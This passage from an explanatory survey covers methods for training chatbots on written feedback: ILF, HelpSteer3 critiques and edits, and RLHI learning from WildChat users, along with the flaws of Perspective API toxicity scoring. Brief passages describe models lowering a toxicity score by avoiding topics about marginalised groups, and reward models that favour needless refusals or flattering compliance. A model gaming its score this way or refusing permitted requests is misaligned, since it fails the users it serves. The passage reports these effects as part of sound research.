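The instructions to GPT-3.5 may explain this. They contained ten sample replies with the correct phrase for each. In one, a user asks how to find out whether their girlfriend is cheating, and the researchers labelled a reply that asks for more detail, including how the user feels, "Harmless and very helpful". In another pair, a user asks what an ethnic slur means. The reply that correctly identifies it as a racist slur is labelled "Harmful", while "I'm sorry, I don't know" is labelled "Harmless and helpful". A judge that follows these examples will reward sympathetic questions and evasions. The 49% improvement is real, but it was measured by that standard.

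### Free comments on summaries

Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested fixed phrases and free comments on the same task, summarising Reddit posts. With fixed phrases from "Horrible" to "Excellent", the trained model wrote summaries that GPT-4 preferred 50% of the time over those of a model trained with PPO, and they were about a third shorter. Training used about 19,000 posts instead of 116,000, but the system wrote and scored 96 summaries of each post, so the reduction is smaller than it sounds.

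For the other version, GPT-3.5 wrote a comment of up to ten words on each summary's coherence, accuracy and coverage, such as "Lacks coverage of trip details and wife's perspective." After six rounds, the model was no better than when it started. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time, and to PPO's only 33% of the time. The model's average score from the reward model fell from 2.89 to 2.82.

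The researchers blame the quality of the comments. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself when commenting on the same summary, but it chose more consistently among fixed phrases. They add that small models may struggle to process longer feedback.

The method itself may also be a problem. The system needs a comment before it can write a good summary of a new post, but nobody can write a specific comment on a summary that doesn't exist yet. The researchers therefore used comments from earlier summaries with top marks, such as "Accurate, concise, and well-structured summary," which is close to saying "Excellent". The remark about the wife's perspective helps the model understand one bad summary, but it doesn't describe anything to ask for in a summary of a post about a landlord. ILF and HelpSteer3 have used free-form critiques successfully by having a model revise the answer that the critique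 describes.

No person wrote any of the comments, so the failure is weak evidence about comments from people. But it is consistent with the FITS results, in which training chatbots to predict human comments also made poor use of them.

### What an automatic toxicity score misses and wrongly flags

Perspective API both labelled the training data and scored the model's outputs in the toxicity test, so a model trained this way can learn the API's errors without getting a worse score. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the API in 2017 and defined a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the API. They found that Jigsaw's annotators could mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of the definition, although the published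 wording requires both.

The score doesn't measure how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it, so ALT's 0.082 doesn't mean that 8% of readers would take offence. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a test set in which half the comments were toxic, far more than in ordinary conversation.

Many of the errors arise because the API judges a piece of text alone, without knowing who is speaking or what came before. Hartmann and colleagues collect these examples from other studies:

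- It wrongly flags African American English, slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself, and replies that argue against hatred. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.
- It misses hostility that depends on background knowledge. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score for detecting incivility, a measure that counts both missed and false detections, was 0.33 out of 1.
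- It varies between languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Text that is hostile but polite is a particular problem for models trained against a toxicity score. The ALT paper gives two continuations of the opening "The reason why the Muslims were unable to". In Quark's, they could not found a city in North Africa because they lacked infrastructure. In ALT's, they could not "make an effective contribution to the political process" in the Indian state of Gujarat. The paper presents both as examples of detoxified text, and neither contains a rude word, but both accept the opening's premise about Muslims and add a failing that fits it. A person rating the text for toxicity might object, but a system that looks mainly for abusive words has little to detect.

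A classifier's false alarms also do damage. If it tends to flag text that mentions Muslims or gay people, a model can lower its toxicity score by avoiding those subjects. Faal and colleagues cite two studies in which detoxified models became worse at handling the dialects and language of marginalised groups, especially when detoxification was stronger. Faal and colleagues trained their own reward model on about 1.8 million human-labelled comments, and designed it to separate mentions of a group from abuse of it. They report that a small GPT-2 trained with this reward model produced less toxic text than earlier methods did on prompts about gender, race and religion, though this too was measured by automatic scores.

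Hartmann and colleagues describe how the errors accumulate when developers use one tool throughout development. The API removes harmless text in a dialect from the training data, so the model writes less in that dialect. When the API grades the model, it doesn't penalize the dialect's absence, which may even improve the score. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with Quark inherit the API's biases.

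The API did better than academic classifiers at finding hate speech in realistic tests, though its results were still poor. Its closed competitors may be worse. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the API's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it.

### After Perspective API

Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone product of this kind. After that date, nobody will be able to follow Pozzobon and colleagues' advice to re-score old text alongside new, so a method developed in 2027 can't be compared directly with ALT's 0.082. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but the archive can't provide scores for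 any other text.

Evaluators in 2026 have several alternatives to Perspective API, each with limits that Hartmann and colleagues describe. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it shares much of the old definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but the company can change the model behind it, as Google did with Perspective API.

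Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as input along with the text, so an evaluator can change the definition of harm and include the context of a conversation. Other researchers ask a general language model to judge, as Ali and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. The results of both approaches depend on the written instructions, sometimes heavily, as GPT-3.5's ten examples show. Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing those instructions and using human labels for new evaluations where possible.

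## ILF and HelpSteer3: written critiques used to revise answers

ALT gained nothing from free-form comments on earlier summaries, and the FITS chatbots gained little from learning to predict people's comments. A more direct approach is to give a language model a reply and a comment on it, and ask for a better version. The developer can then train a chatbot on that version or send it to the user.

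### Revise, choose and imitate

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call their method imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF. It has four steps:

1. A model produces an answer, and a person writes what is wrong with it.
2. A language model reads the original request, the answer and the comment, and writes several revisions.
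3. A scoring step picks the revision that best follows the comment.
4. The developer trains the original model to produce that revision from the request alone.

JUICER also used comments to rewrite bad replies, but it first had to train its corrector on human corrections, whereas ILF relies on a large model's general ability to follow instructions.

Take the curt sourdough reply, "No. It needs feeding." The rater's comment was that it is correct but brusque, and doesn't say how much or how often. The scoring step asks a language model whether a revision incorporates the comment, and computes

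R = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.63 and "No" 0.07, R is 0.90. Here are three invented revisions:

| Revision | R |
|---|---|
| "Don't throw it out, it's only hungry. Keep a spoonful and add 50 g each of flour and water every twelve hours." | 0.90 |
| "No. Add 50 g each of flour and water every twelve hours." | 0.60 |
| "Don't worry, it's only hungry! Feed it and it should recover." | 0.35 |

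The first revision wins. The training example consists of the user's question and this reply, without the curt reply or the comment, so the chatbot learns to give a full and friendly answer before anyone complains. If x is the user's message and y* the chosen revision, training maximises the average of

log p_new(y* | x).

This is ordinary fine-tuning, but Scheurer and colleagues derive it from a more general goal, a chatbot that gives each reply y a probability proportional to e^(kR(y)), where k is a constant. Nobody can list every possible reply, so they sample a few revisions and weight each by e^(kR)/q, where q is the probability that the whole process would produce that revision. They can't calculate q, so they assume it is the same for every revision. With k = 1, the three revisions above would get weights of 43%, 32% and 25%. With k = 10, the first would get 95%. ILF lets k grow without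 limit, which leaves only the revision with the highest R, even if the others are close.

### What ILF did for summaries

In 2023, only the largest models could revise text reliably enough to be useful. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The 175-billion-parameter model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion model 8% and the 1-billion model under 2%.

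The main ILF experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, not conversation, so it can't show whether ILF makes a chatbot more helpful or more pleasant. Annotators commented on the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries written by an instruction-tuned GPT-3. About 77% of the comments were about important omissions, and 16% were about accuracy. The researchers generated five revisions of each summary and trained plain GPT-3 on the best one. They used plain GPT-3 because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned version.

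Human evaluators then compared the systems' summaries with ones that annotators had written:

| System | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Trained to write a comment and then a revision | 26.1% |
| Trained on human summaries | 35.4% |
| ILF | 36.0% |
| Best of 64 summaries, chosen by a reward model | 45.1% |
| ILF, then best of 64 | 50.8% |

Scheurer and colleagues say that ILF outperforms training on human summaries. Its lead was 2.4 points in an earlier evaluation and is 0.6 here. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so it is safer to say that the two did about equally well. The reward model, trained on comparisons made by the same annotators, did better than either, though it needed 64 attempts at every summary. Adding ILF to it improved the result further, which suggests that the comments contained information the comparisons did not.

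Comments were slow to write, however. Annotators took 62 seconds on average to compare two summaries, 183 seconds to write a comment and 196 seconds to write a whole summary. Commenting therefore saved almost no time over writing the ideal summary, at least when the summary was about 41 tokens, or roughly 30 words. The saving should be larger for a long answer with one mistake.

Evaluators also compared the revisions with the original summaries, and judged whether each revision fixed the main fault named in the comment:

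| Text | Preferred to the original | Fixed the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without a comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with a comment, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revision with a comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Human summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Asking for a better summary without supplying the comment brought much of the improvement. Supplying the comment raised the share of revisions that fixed the named fault by 19 points, but raised the preference rate by only 4.5 points. Even the best of five revisions left the main fault in place over 40% of the time.

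The scoring step was weak too. In a separate test, the revision it chose beat a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, while the longest revision did so 65% of the time, presumably because most comments were about omissions. In a smaller 2022 study, Scheurer and colleagues chose the revision closest in meaning to the comment. That worked when the researchers wrote the comments themselves and said what to improve, but it did no better than chance when 31 annotators wrote more freely.

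Anthropic had already applied a similar method to a chatbot in Constitutional AI, which Scheurer and colleagues describe as a case of ILF with feedback from a language model.

### HelpSteer3: critiques from 7,000 people

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) returned to human critics on a much larger scale in *HelpSteer3*. Their employer, NVIDIA, had two contractors recruit over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries. Most of the prompts came from ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share, and about 17 other models wrote the replies.

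Annotators read two responses to each prompt and wrote an English critique of each, 2 to 10 sentences and 50 to 250 words long. Each critique had to begin by stating whether the response was "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful. Annotators could check facts online but could not use a language model. Those working on scientific and programming tasks needed relevant qualifications. The finished critiques average 438 characters, or roughly 70 words.

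Three to five people critiqued each reply, and Wang and colleagues kept the three whose verdicts agreed most, because they had found that an annotator who disagreed with all the others had usually made a mistake. If even those three disagreed widely, they dropped the reply. This left 81,642 replies with critiques. The filter is sensible for questions about Python, but on questions of tone it could remove the one annotator who noticed that a reply was condescending. Majority votes had the same problem in the DICES data.

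A separate group of annotators edited replies to follow the critiques. Wang and colleagues left out replies that most critics called perfect, which needed no editing, and those that most called unhelpful, which needed a complete rewrite. The editors wrote a summary of their changes, and a language model compared it with each critique to identify the ones they had used. The resulting set contains 14,461 replies with edits and an average of 2.3 critiques per edit.

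Annotators judged replies on "overall helpfulness". For code, they could also consider whether it had enough comments and followed good practice, and for replies in other languages, they could object if the chatbot had used the wrong one. Wang and colleagues mention no instruction about warmth or politeness. They also filtered out prompts and replies with harmful content, profanity or stereotypes, so annotators had little toxicity to criticise. Like InstructGPT's raters, the annotators had to guess what the user wanted, whereas RLHI revises replies using the user's next message.

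### A model that criticises and a model that edits

Wang and colleagues trained two models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model. The feedback model learned to critique a reply, and the edit model learned to revise a reply based on up to three critiques.

At first, the edit model returned about 30% of replies unchanged, even when the critiques contained clear requests for changes. This happened because fine-tuning penalizes copying only slightly. If an editor changes 10 words in a 200-word reply, a model that copies the original still gets the other 190 right.

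Wang and colleagues stopped the copying by training a reward model on comparisons. In an early round, some editors had ignored the critiques and followed their own opinions, and the contractor had sent those tasks back. That left 3,274 replies with both a bad edit and a good one. The reward model was trained to score the good edit above both the bad edit and the unedited reply, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the edit model to produce edits that scored higher.

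The system answers a prompt without human involvement. It takes a draft from any chatbot, generates ten critiques of it, discards those that call the draft perfect, and picks up to three of the rest at random. The edit model then uses these critiques to revise the draft.

### Gains and costs

Wang and colleagues tested the system mainly on Nemotron, NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A version of GPT-4 judged the answers on all three benchmarks below. AlpacaEval has the easiest prompts and Arena Hard the hardest.

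| Version of Nemotron | AlpacaEval | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron criticises and edits its own draft | 64.6 | 9.11 | 84.6 |
| Trained edit model without critiques | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Trained models with critiques, before reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
| Full system | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |

On easy prompts, editing without critiques did best. Critiques helped only on hard prompts, where the margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so the improvement from 85.0 to 87.0 could be chance. The gain was much clearer for plain Llama 3.3, which rose from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard. Model size mattered, as it had for ILF. Feedback and edit models with 8 billion parameters, trained without reinforcement learning, lowered the Arena Hard scores of both chatbots the researchers tried them on.

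The largest gains came from repeating the draft-and-revise process many times. The system wrote eight drafts, revised each with 16 critiques, and used a reward model to choose the best result, which scored 91.0 on Arena Hard. Writing 16 drafts and choosing the best, without critiques, used about as much compute and scored 88.5. A newer selection model raised the critique system's score to 92.7, just above the 92.3 of DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model in early 2025. Wang and colleagues report no score for uncritiqued drafts chosen by the newer selection model, so it is unclear how much of that last gain depended on critiques.

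This setup generates about 16 times as many tokens as a single answer. Much of the work can run in parallel, so users would wait only about twice as long.

More than half of Arena Hard's prompts involve programming, which is a different test from comforting someone after a bad day. Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare original and revised answers to 50 general prompts. Of the 44 usable comparisons, people judged the revised answer better in 16, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If revision made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the 23 comparisons with a preference would happen about 9% of the time. The main reasons people gave for preferring the revisions were accuracy, coherence and concision.

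A developer can also critique and revise answers just once, then train a chatbot on the revised answers, as in ILF's last step. Wang and colleagues did this with answers to about 22,000 prompts. Llama 3.3's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 88.8 with a single answer per prompt, but Nemotron had written the drafts, so much of that gain may come from imitating a stronger model. Nemotron's own score rose from 85.0 to 88.4.

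### Learning to answer well without the critique

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a practical problem with training models to revise their answers after a critique. The researchers found that when reinforcement learning rewards both the first answer and the revision, the revision improves but the first answer hardly changes. Users usually want a good first answer, and nobody will have written a critique to help the model produce it.

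Their first method, self-distillation, uses the second attempt to train the first. The model revises its answer with the critique in view, and training then adjusts how likely it is to produce that revised answer from the original prompt alone. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on

A = R(revised answer) − average R of the first attempts,

where R is a numerical reward between 0 and 1.

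Suppose a model attempts a puzzle four times and is right once, so its average reward is 0.25. After critiques, all four revisions are right. Each has A = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and training makes all of them more likely. A wrong revision would have A = −0.25 and become less likely. It is more common to subtract the average reward of the revisions instead. Here that would give 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing when the critiques had worked best. With eight revisions that each have a 95% chance of being right, this would happen on about two puzzles in three.

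The revisions come from a model that has read a critique, but the model being trained answers without one. The standard correction weights each answer by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. In a long answer, small differences between these probabilities multiply. If each of 200 tokens is 2% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.018, and another answer might have a ratio hundreds of times larger. Song and colleagues found that this variation did more harm than the bias the weights were meant to remove, so they left the weights out.

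Training only on successful revisions, much as ILF does, is a special case of their formula. It performed worse in their tests, and they attribute this to its not using failures.

The second method, feedback modelling, also trains the model to predict the critique, much as Weston's forward prediction did. Results with this idea have been mixed. It achieved little in FITS, and the GPT-3 trained to write both comments and revisions did worse than ILF. Song and colleagues add it to ordinary reinforcement learning. A model trained this way can also write a critique of its own first answer and then revise it.

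They report that both methods consistently beat standard reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. None of these tasks tests how a chatbot treats people in conversation. The method still needs the reward R for every answer. A program can compute this reward for a puzzle, but a developer training for kindness would need both a critique and a reliable score.

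### When words carry more than a score

A comment can hold more information than a number, but it doesn't always. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions under which it does. They model a learner that never sees its reward. The learner has a set of hypotheses about what is wanted and can test whether a comment contradicts a given hypothesis, so comments help by ruling hypotheses out.

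Xu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension, the length of the longest series of attempts in which every attempt could still teach the learner something. An attempt is informative in this sense if two hypotheses that fit all the earlier feedback predict clearly different rewards for it.

One of their examples is a solution with L steps and S possible choices at each step. The last column applies their formulas to five steps with ten choices each, ignoring constant factors:

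| What the feedback contains | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The correct version of that step | L | 5 |
| The complete solution | constant | 1 |

The FITS comment "You are talking nonsense!" belongs in the first row, even though it is text. "That smell means hunger" belongs in the third row because it replaces the mistaken step in the warm sourdough reply.

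This advantage assumes that the learner's hypotheses include the true one, that the learner understands the comments, and that the comments are unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other. Occasional carelessness only adds noise. But if most raters wrongly believe that a smell of nail-polish remover means a starter has spoiled, their comments will consistently favour the wrong hypothesis.

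The theory also assumes one fixed reward. This assumption suits mathematics better than niceness, because one rater may find a reply friendly and another may find it gushing. The theory describes a learner that keeps trying the same problem, whereas ILF and HelpSteer3 train on comments about thousands of different problems.

### Critiques that sound right

ILF's scoring step checks whether a revision follows the comment, so a revision can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a fourth sourdough revision reads, "Don't worry, it's only hungry! Give it 50 g each of sugar and water every twelve hours." It is friendly and gives an amount and a schedule, so it could easily score above 0.90. But a starter needs flour, and a chatbot trained on this revision would learn to recommend sugar.

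Vague critiques are another problem. Wang and colleagues noticed that many of their feedback model's critiques described a reply without suggesting any improvement, and estimated that only about two of the three critiques given to the edit model were useful. For their larger runs, they generated up to 64 critiques per draft and ranked them by how many of the words "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" and "but" they contained. A vague critique such as "Good, but it could benefit from more detail" contains two of these words, yet the edit model could satisfy it by making almost any answer longer.

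The human edits show that a revision can follow a critique exactly and hardly improve the answer. In the paper's example, the prompt is just "Tourism marriage", and the reply lists eight features of destination weddings. One critic says that "unique experiences" doesn't need its own item. The edit classed as good deletes that item and changes little else. The edit classed as bad also explains that some couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad to avoid paperwork. That is arguably the most useful sentence in either version, but no critic had asked for it. The reward model learned from pairs like this one. Wang and colleagues sided with the critics because, when they inspected such disagreements, the critics were right much more often than the editors, who could save themselves work by ignoring a serious fault.

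Critiques can also be confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues print three critiques that their feedback model wrote of a literature review on AI in patient care. Two praise the format of the citations and the third calls some references off topic, but none addresses whether the references exist. When Nemotron, without special training, was asked to criticise a review on the same subject, it called the citations fictional and gave "Char, D. S., et al. (2018)" as an example. But Danton Char and two colleagues did publish a paper on the ethics of machine learning in health care in 2018, so an edit model that followed this critique might have deleted a real source.

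## RLHI: learning from what users say next

The people who wrote critiques for HelpSteer3 had to guess what the user who wrote each prompt wanted. Users often reveal this in their next message, when they complain, repeat the request or ask for a change. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, train chatbots on these messages. They call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI).

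### What people write after a reply

The messages come from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), people had these conversations through the website Hugging Face between April 2023 and May 2024, and agreed to share them. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the users' messages into five kinds:

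| Kind of message | Share | Example from WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% | "how begin conversation with girl that i like" |
| New request | 40.40% | "teach me speak english" |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | 26.51% | "i said 2000 + word" |
| Renewed attempt without feedback | 4.77% | "give me 20 more" |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | "Thank you" |

Users retry a request with feedback 21 times as often as they offer praise, perhaps because satisfied users leave. These retries make up 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn of a conversation.

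The counts depend heavily on what qualifies as feedback. GPT-4o's prompt included the user's first request and the later message but not the chatbot's reply, so GPT-4o couldn't check whether the reply had failed. One user asked what wearing a hood signified in a particular world, then how different social classes there saw it. GPT-4o classed the second question as a renewed attempt with feedback, but the user may just have been curious. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats relevant follow-up questions as a mild sign of approval, so the two studies could classify the same message in opposite ways.

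Peng and colleagues found explicit feedback in only 18% of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, while the equivalent figure from Jin and colleagues' table is 38%. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. Nearly half of the follow-ups came from the fifth turn or later, where feedback is most common.

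### Turning a complaint into a training pair

One of RLHI's two methods, user-guided rewrites, uses the renewed attempts with feedback. Jin and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

Suppose the chatbot gives the curt sourdough reply, "No. It needs feeding.", and the user writes, "feed it how much?" RLHI uses the question to improve the reply:

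1. Llama revises its reply to take account of the user's message. It might write, "No. Keep a spoonful and add 50 g each of flour and water every twelve hours."
2. A language model reads the user's messages from all their conversations and lists up to five points about how they like the chatbot to respond. This summary is called a persona. Here it might say that the user wants short answers with exact quantities.
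3. A reward model scores both replies with the persona in view. The researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower than the original.
4. DPO trains Llama to prefer the rewrite to the original, given the conversation up to that point and the persona.

The rewriting instructions also require Llama to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, which offers some protection against malicious users. ILF revises replies in much the same way but trains only on the revision, whereas RLHI also trains the model away from the original reply.

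If x is the conversation before the reply, u the persona, y⁺ the rewrite and y⁻ the original, training maximises the average of

log σ( β × [ log( p_new(y⁺ | x, u) / p_start(y⁺ | x, u) ) − log( p_new(y⁻ | x, u) / p_start(y⁻ | x, u) ) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This is ordinary DPO with the persona added to every probability.

The persona matters when users want opposite things. Suppose Ana prefers a warm answer to a question and Ben prefers a blunt one. Let d be the value inside σ when the warm answer is the preferred one. Without personas, the two pairs contribute log σ(d) + log σ(−d), which is highest at d = 0, so training favors neither answer. With personas, d can be 1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, which raises the total from −1.39 to −0.63, and both users can get the answer they prefer.

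The sourdough pair would not reach this stage. Jin and colleagues also drop any pair whose original reply is shorter than 1,878 (presumably characters, or about 300 words), because short replies often result from unclear prompts. The curt sourdough reply has 21 characters. They also drop pairs in which the rewrite scores more than one point above the original, on the grounds that a large gap often means the prompt was ambiguous. These filters may be sensible on average, but they exclude replies that were bad because they were too short, as well as the rewrites with the largest gains in reward-model score.

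WildChat's users were responding to ChatGPT. Jin and colleagues did not want to train Llama on another company's output, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to fit the surrounding conversation. A user's complaint may therefore describe a fault that Llama's reply doesn't have.

### Ranking 64 replies for one person

Many requests receive no feedback. For these, Jin and colleagues developed a second method, user-based rewards. Llama writes 64 replies to a request, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores each one based on the user's persona. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form a pair for DPO. The researchers used online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new replies as it learns.

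For example, if a user's persona includes a liking for statistics, a reply with figures should score higher than an otherwise equally good one without them. The user hasn't commented on any of the 64 replies, so their words affect the result only through the persona. The method therefore depends on the persona summarizing the user accurately and on the reward model applying it sensibly.

### Results on Llama

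To test personalisation, Jin and colleagues took 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each and set aside each user's last five. The trained models answered the messages in those five conversations, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, compared each answer with ChatGPT's original one. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that each model won:

| Training | Fits the persona | Follows instructions | Overall |
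|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Ranking without personas | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Ranking with personas | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the improvement didn't require any information about the user. Rewriting replies without the feedback produced about 70% of the overall gain from feedback-guided rewrites, and ranking without personas produced about 80% of the gain from ranking with them.

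Giving the trained models a persona while they answered raised the overall scores to 54.9 for rewrites and 52.5 for ranking, but slightly reduced how well they followed instructions. This part of the test is somewhat circular, because the judge also used a persona that a model had derived from the same messages with the same instructions. A high score shows that an answer fits the persona, but none of the 100 users said whether the persona was accurate or whether they liked the answer.

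Ten people also judged 50 answers each. They preferred the model trained on feedback-guided rewrites to plain Llama 72.6% of the time, and the model trained by ranking with personas 74.0% of the time. However, they were judging on behalf of strangers. They also compared the trained models only with plain Llama, so the results don't show how much the feedback or the personas contributed.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, ranking with personas had a length-adjusted win rate of 77.9%, compared with 20.9% for plain Llama. But ranking without personas reached 77.0%, and the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other on Arena Hard. Such small differences are expected because neither benchmark supplies a user to adapt to. The 77.9% is therefore mainly evidence for reward models and repeated sampling.

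Training on feedback-guided rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users were simulated. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. A program then wrote comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The comments don't give the answer, but they reliably locate the first mistake, which someone who needs help with the problem may be unable to do. Jin and colleagues also report no results for a model trained on rewrites made without the comments, so we can't tell how much the comments themselves helped.

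The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without filtering, feedback-guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the standard benchmarks. With filtering, the reported gains were 23.4 and 17.7, although the paper's tables imply 22.4 and 22.1. When the model was given personas at inference, rewrites that used the feedback beat those that didn't by 7.9 points on fit with the persona. Training on 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten. User feedback helped much more after a reward model had filtered it. Xu and colleagues had a similar experience with BlenderBot 3x, using crowdworkers' judgements to help sort the public's conversations.

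### How noisy is it?

Liu and colleagues had reported mixed results from WildChat feedback two months earlier. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite replies that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone, and trained small models on the results. This is how Mistral-7B scored:

| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (long, complex requests) |
|---|---|---|
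| Before training | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint to rewrite responses helped with short questions but lowered scores by about 20 points on complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints often concern wishes that users left out of their original request. A model trained on the rewrites learns to guess at unstated wishes, which does harm when users have already specified exactly what they want.

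These results are compatible with RLHI's. Liu and colleagues trained directly on the rewrites, without RLHI's personas, rejected replies or filters, and RLHI gained little without its filters.

Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read some of these messages and saw users thanking the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused, and some users were trying to encourage it to go further. Training on approval can reward this kind of compliance as well as flattery.

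Users also complain about proper refusals. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 labelled replies from WildChat and had a language model look for unjustified complaints about refusals, which led it to correct only 572 labels. Without these corrections, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, but its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The corrections therefore made the reward model safer but also more inclined to reward needless refusals.

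In a more recent study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) attribute some of the apparent noise to the tests. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A large model repaired 86% of the planted errors when asked only to improve the answer, and 96% when it also received feedback explaining the fix. When only the version written with feedback repaired the error, a model judge preferred that version just 55% of the time.

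Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare rewrites and GPT-4 to score the benchmarks, so they may have underestimated the value of feedback. RLHI's filter could have the same weakness, because it discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original, even if the user was right. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revision but not training. For the errors they planted, they simulated feedback that was always correct, and the large model's success rate rose by only 3.4 points when the feedback was just that something was wrong.

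It is also possible to learn from a user's message without a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability of each token in the chatbot's reply before and after the model has seen the user's next message:

A = log( p(token | conversation, next message) / p(token | conversation) ).

In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the chatbot replies "YES, water is wet.", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 50% before the model reads the objection and 5% after. A is then log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

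Training an 8-billion-parameter model with this method on WildChat conversations selected for feedback raised its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on a random sample raised it to 50.7% but slightly lowered the model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The gains are small but suggest that unfiltered conversations need not do much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues caution that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

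### Whose idea of pleasant?

Even an accurate complaint may apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. If a developer trained a chatbot on the corrected recipe alone, the chatbot might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. The researchers used a model to check real feedback for this problem, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to all users who asked the same question.

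Users prefer different tones. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. It labelled 84.5% as preferring "serious, formal, and professional responses" and 4.9% as preferring "casual, friendly, and humorous responses". The other 10.6% showed no clear preference. If these labels are even roughly right, a chatbot trained to be casual with everyone would annoy many users, and one that was always formal would disappoint a few hundred of the 5,000. Preferences also vary with the task. Some users wanted step-by-step reasoning for mathematics but quick takeaways for everyday advice.

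The figures can't show how warm a chatbot should be, though, because a model inferred users' preferences from what they typed and nobody asked them directly. People often specify the tone of a text they need, rather than the tone they want the chatbot to use with them. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and training then penalises words such as "Hey". The penalty is useful for work emails, but the request doesn't show that the user would want a formal answer about a bereavement.

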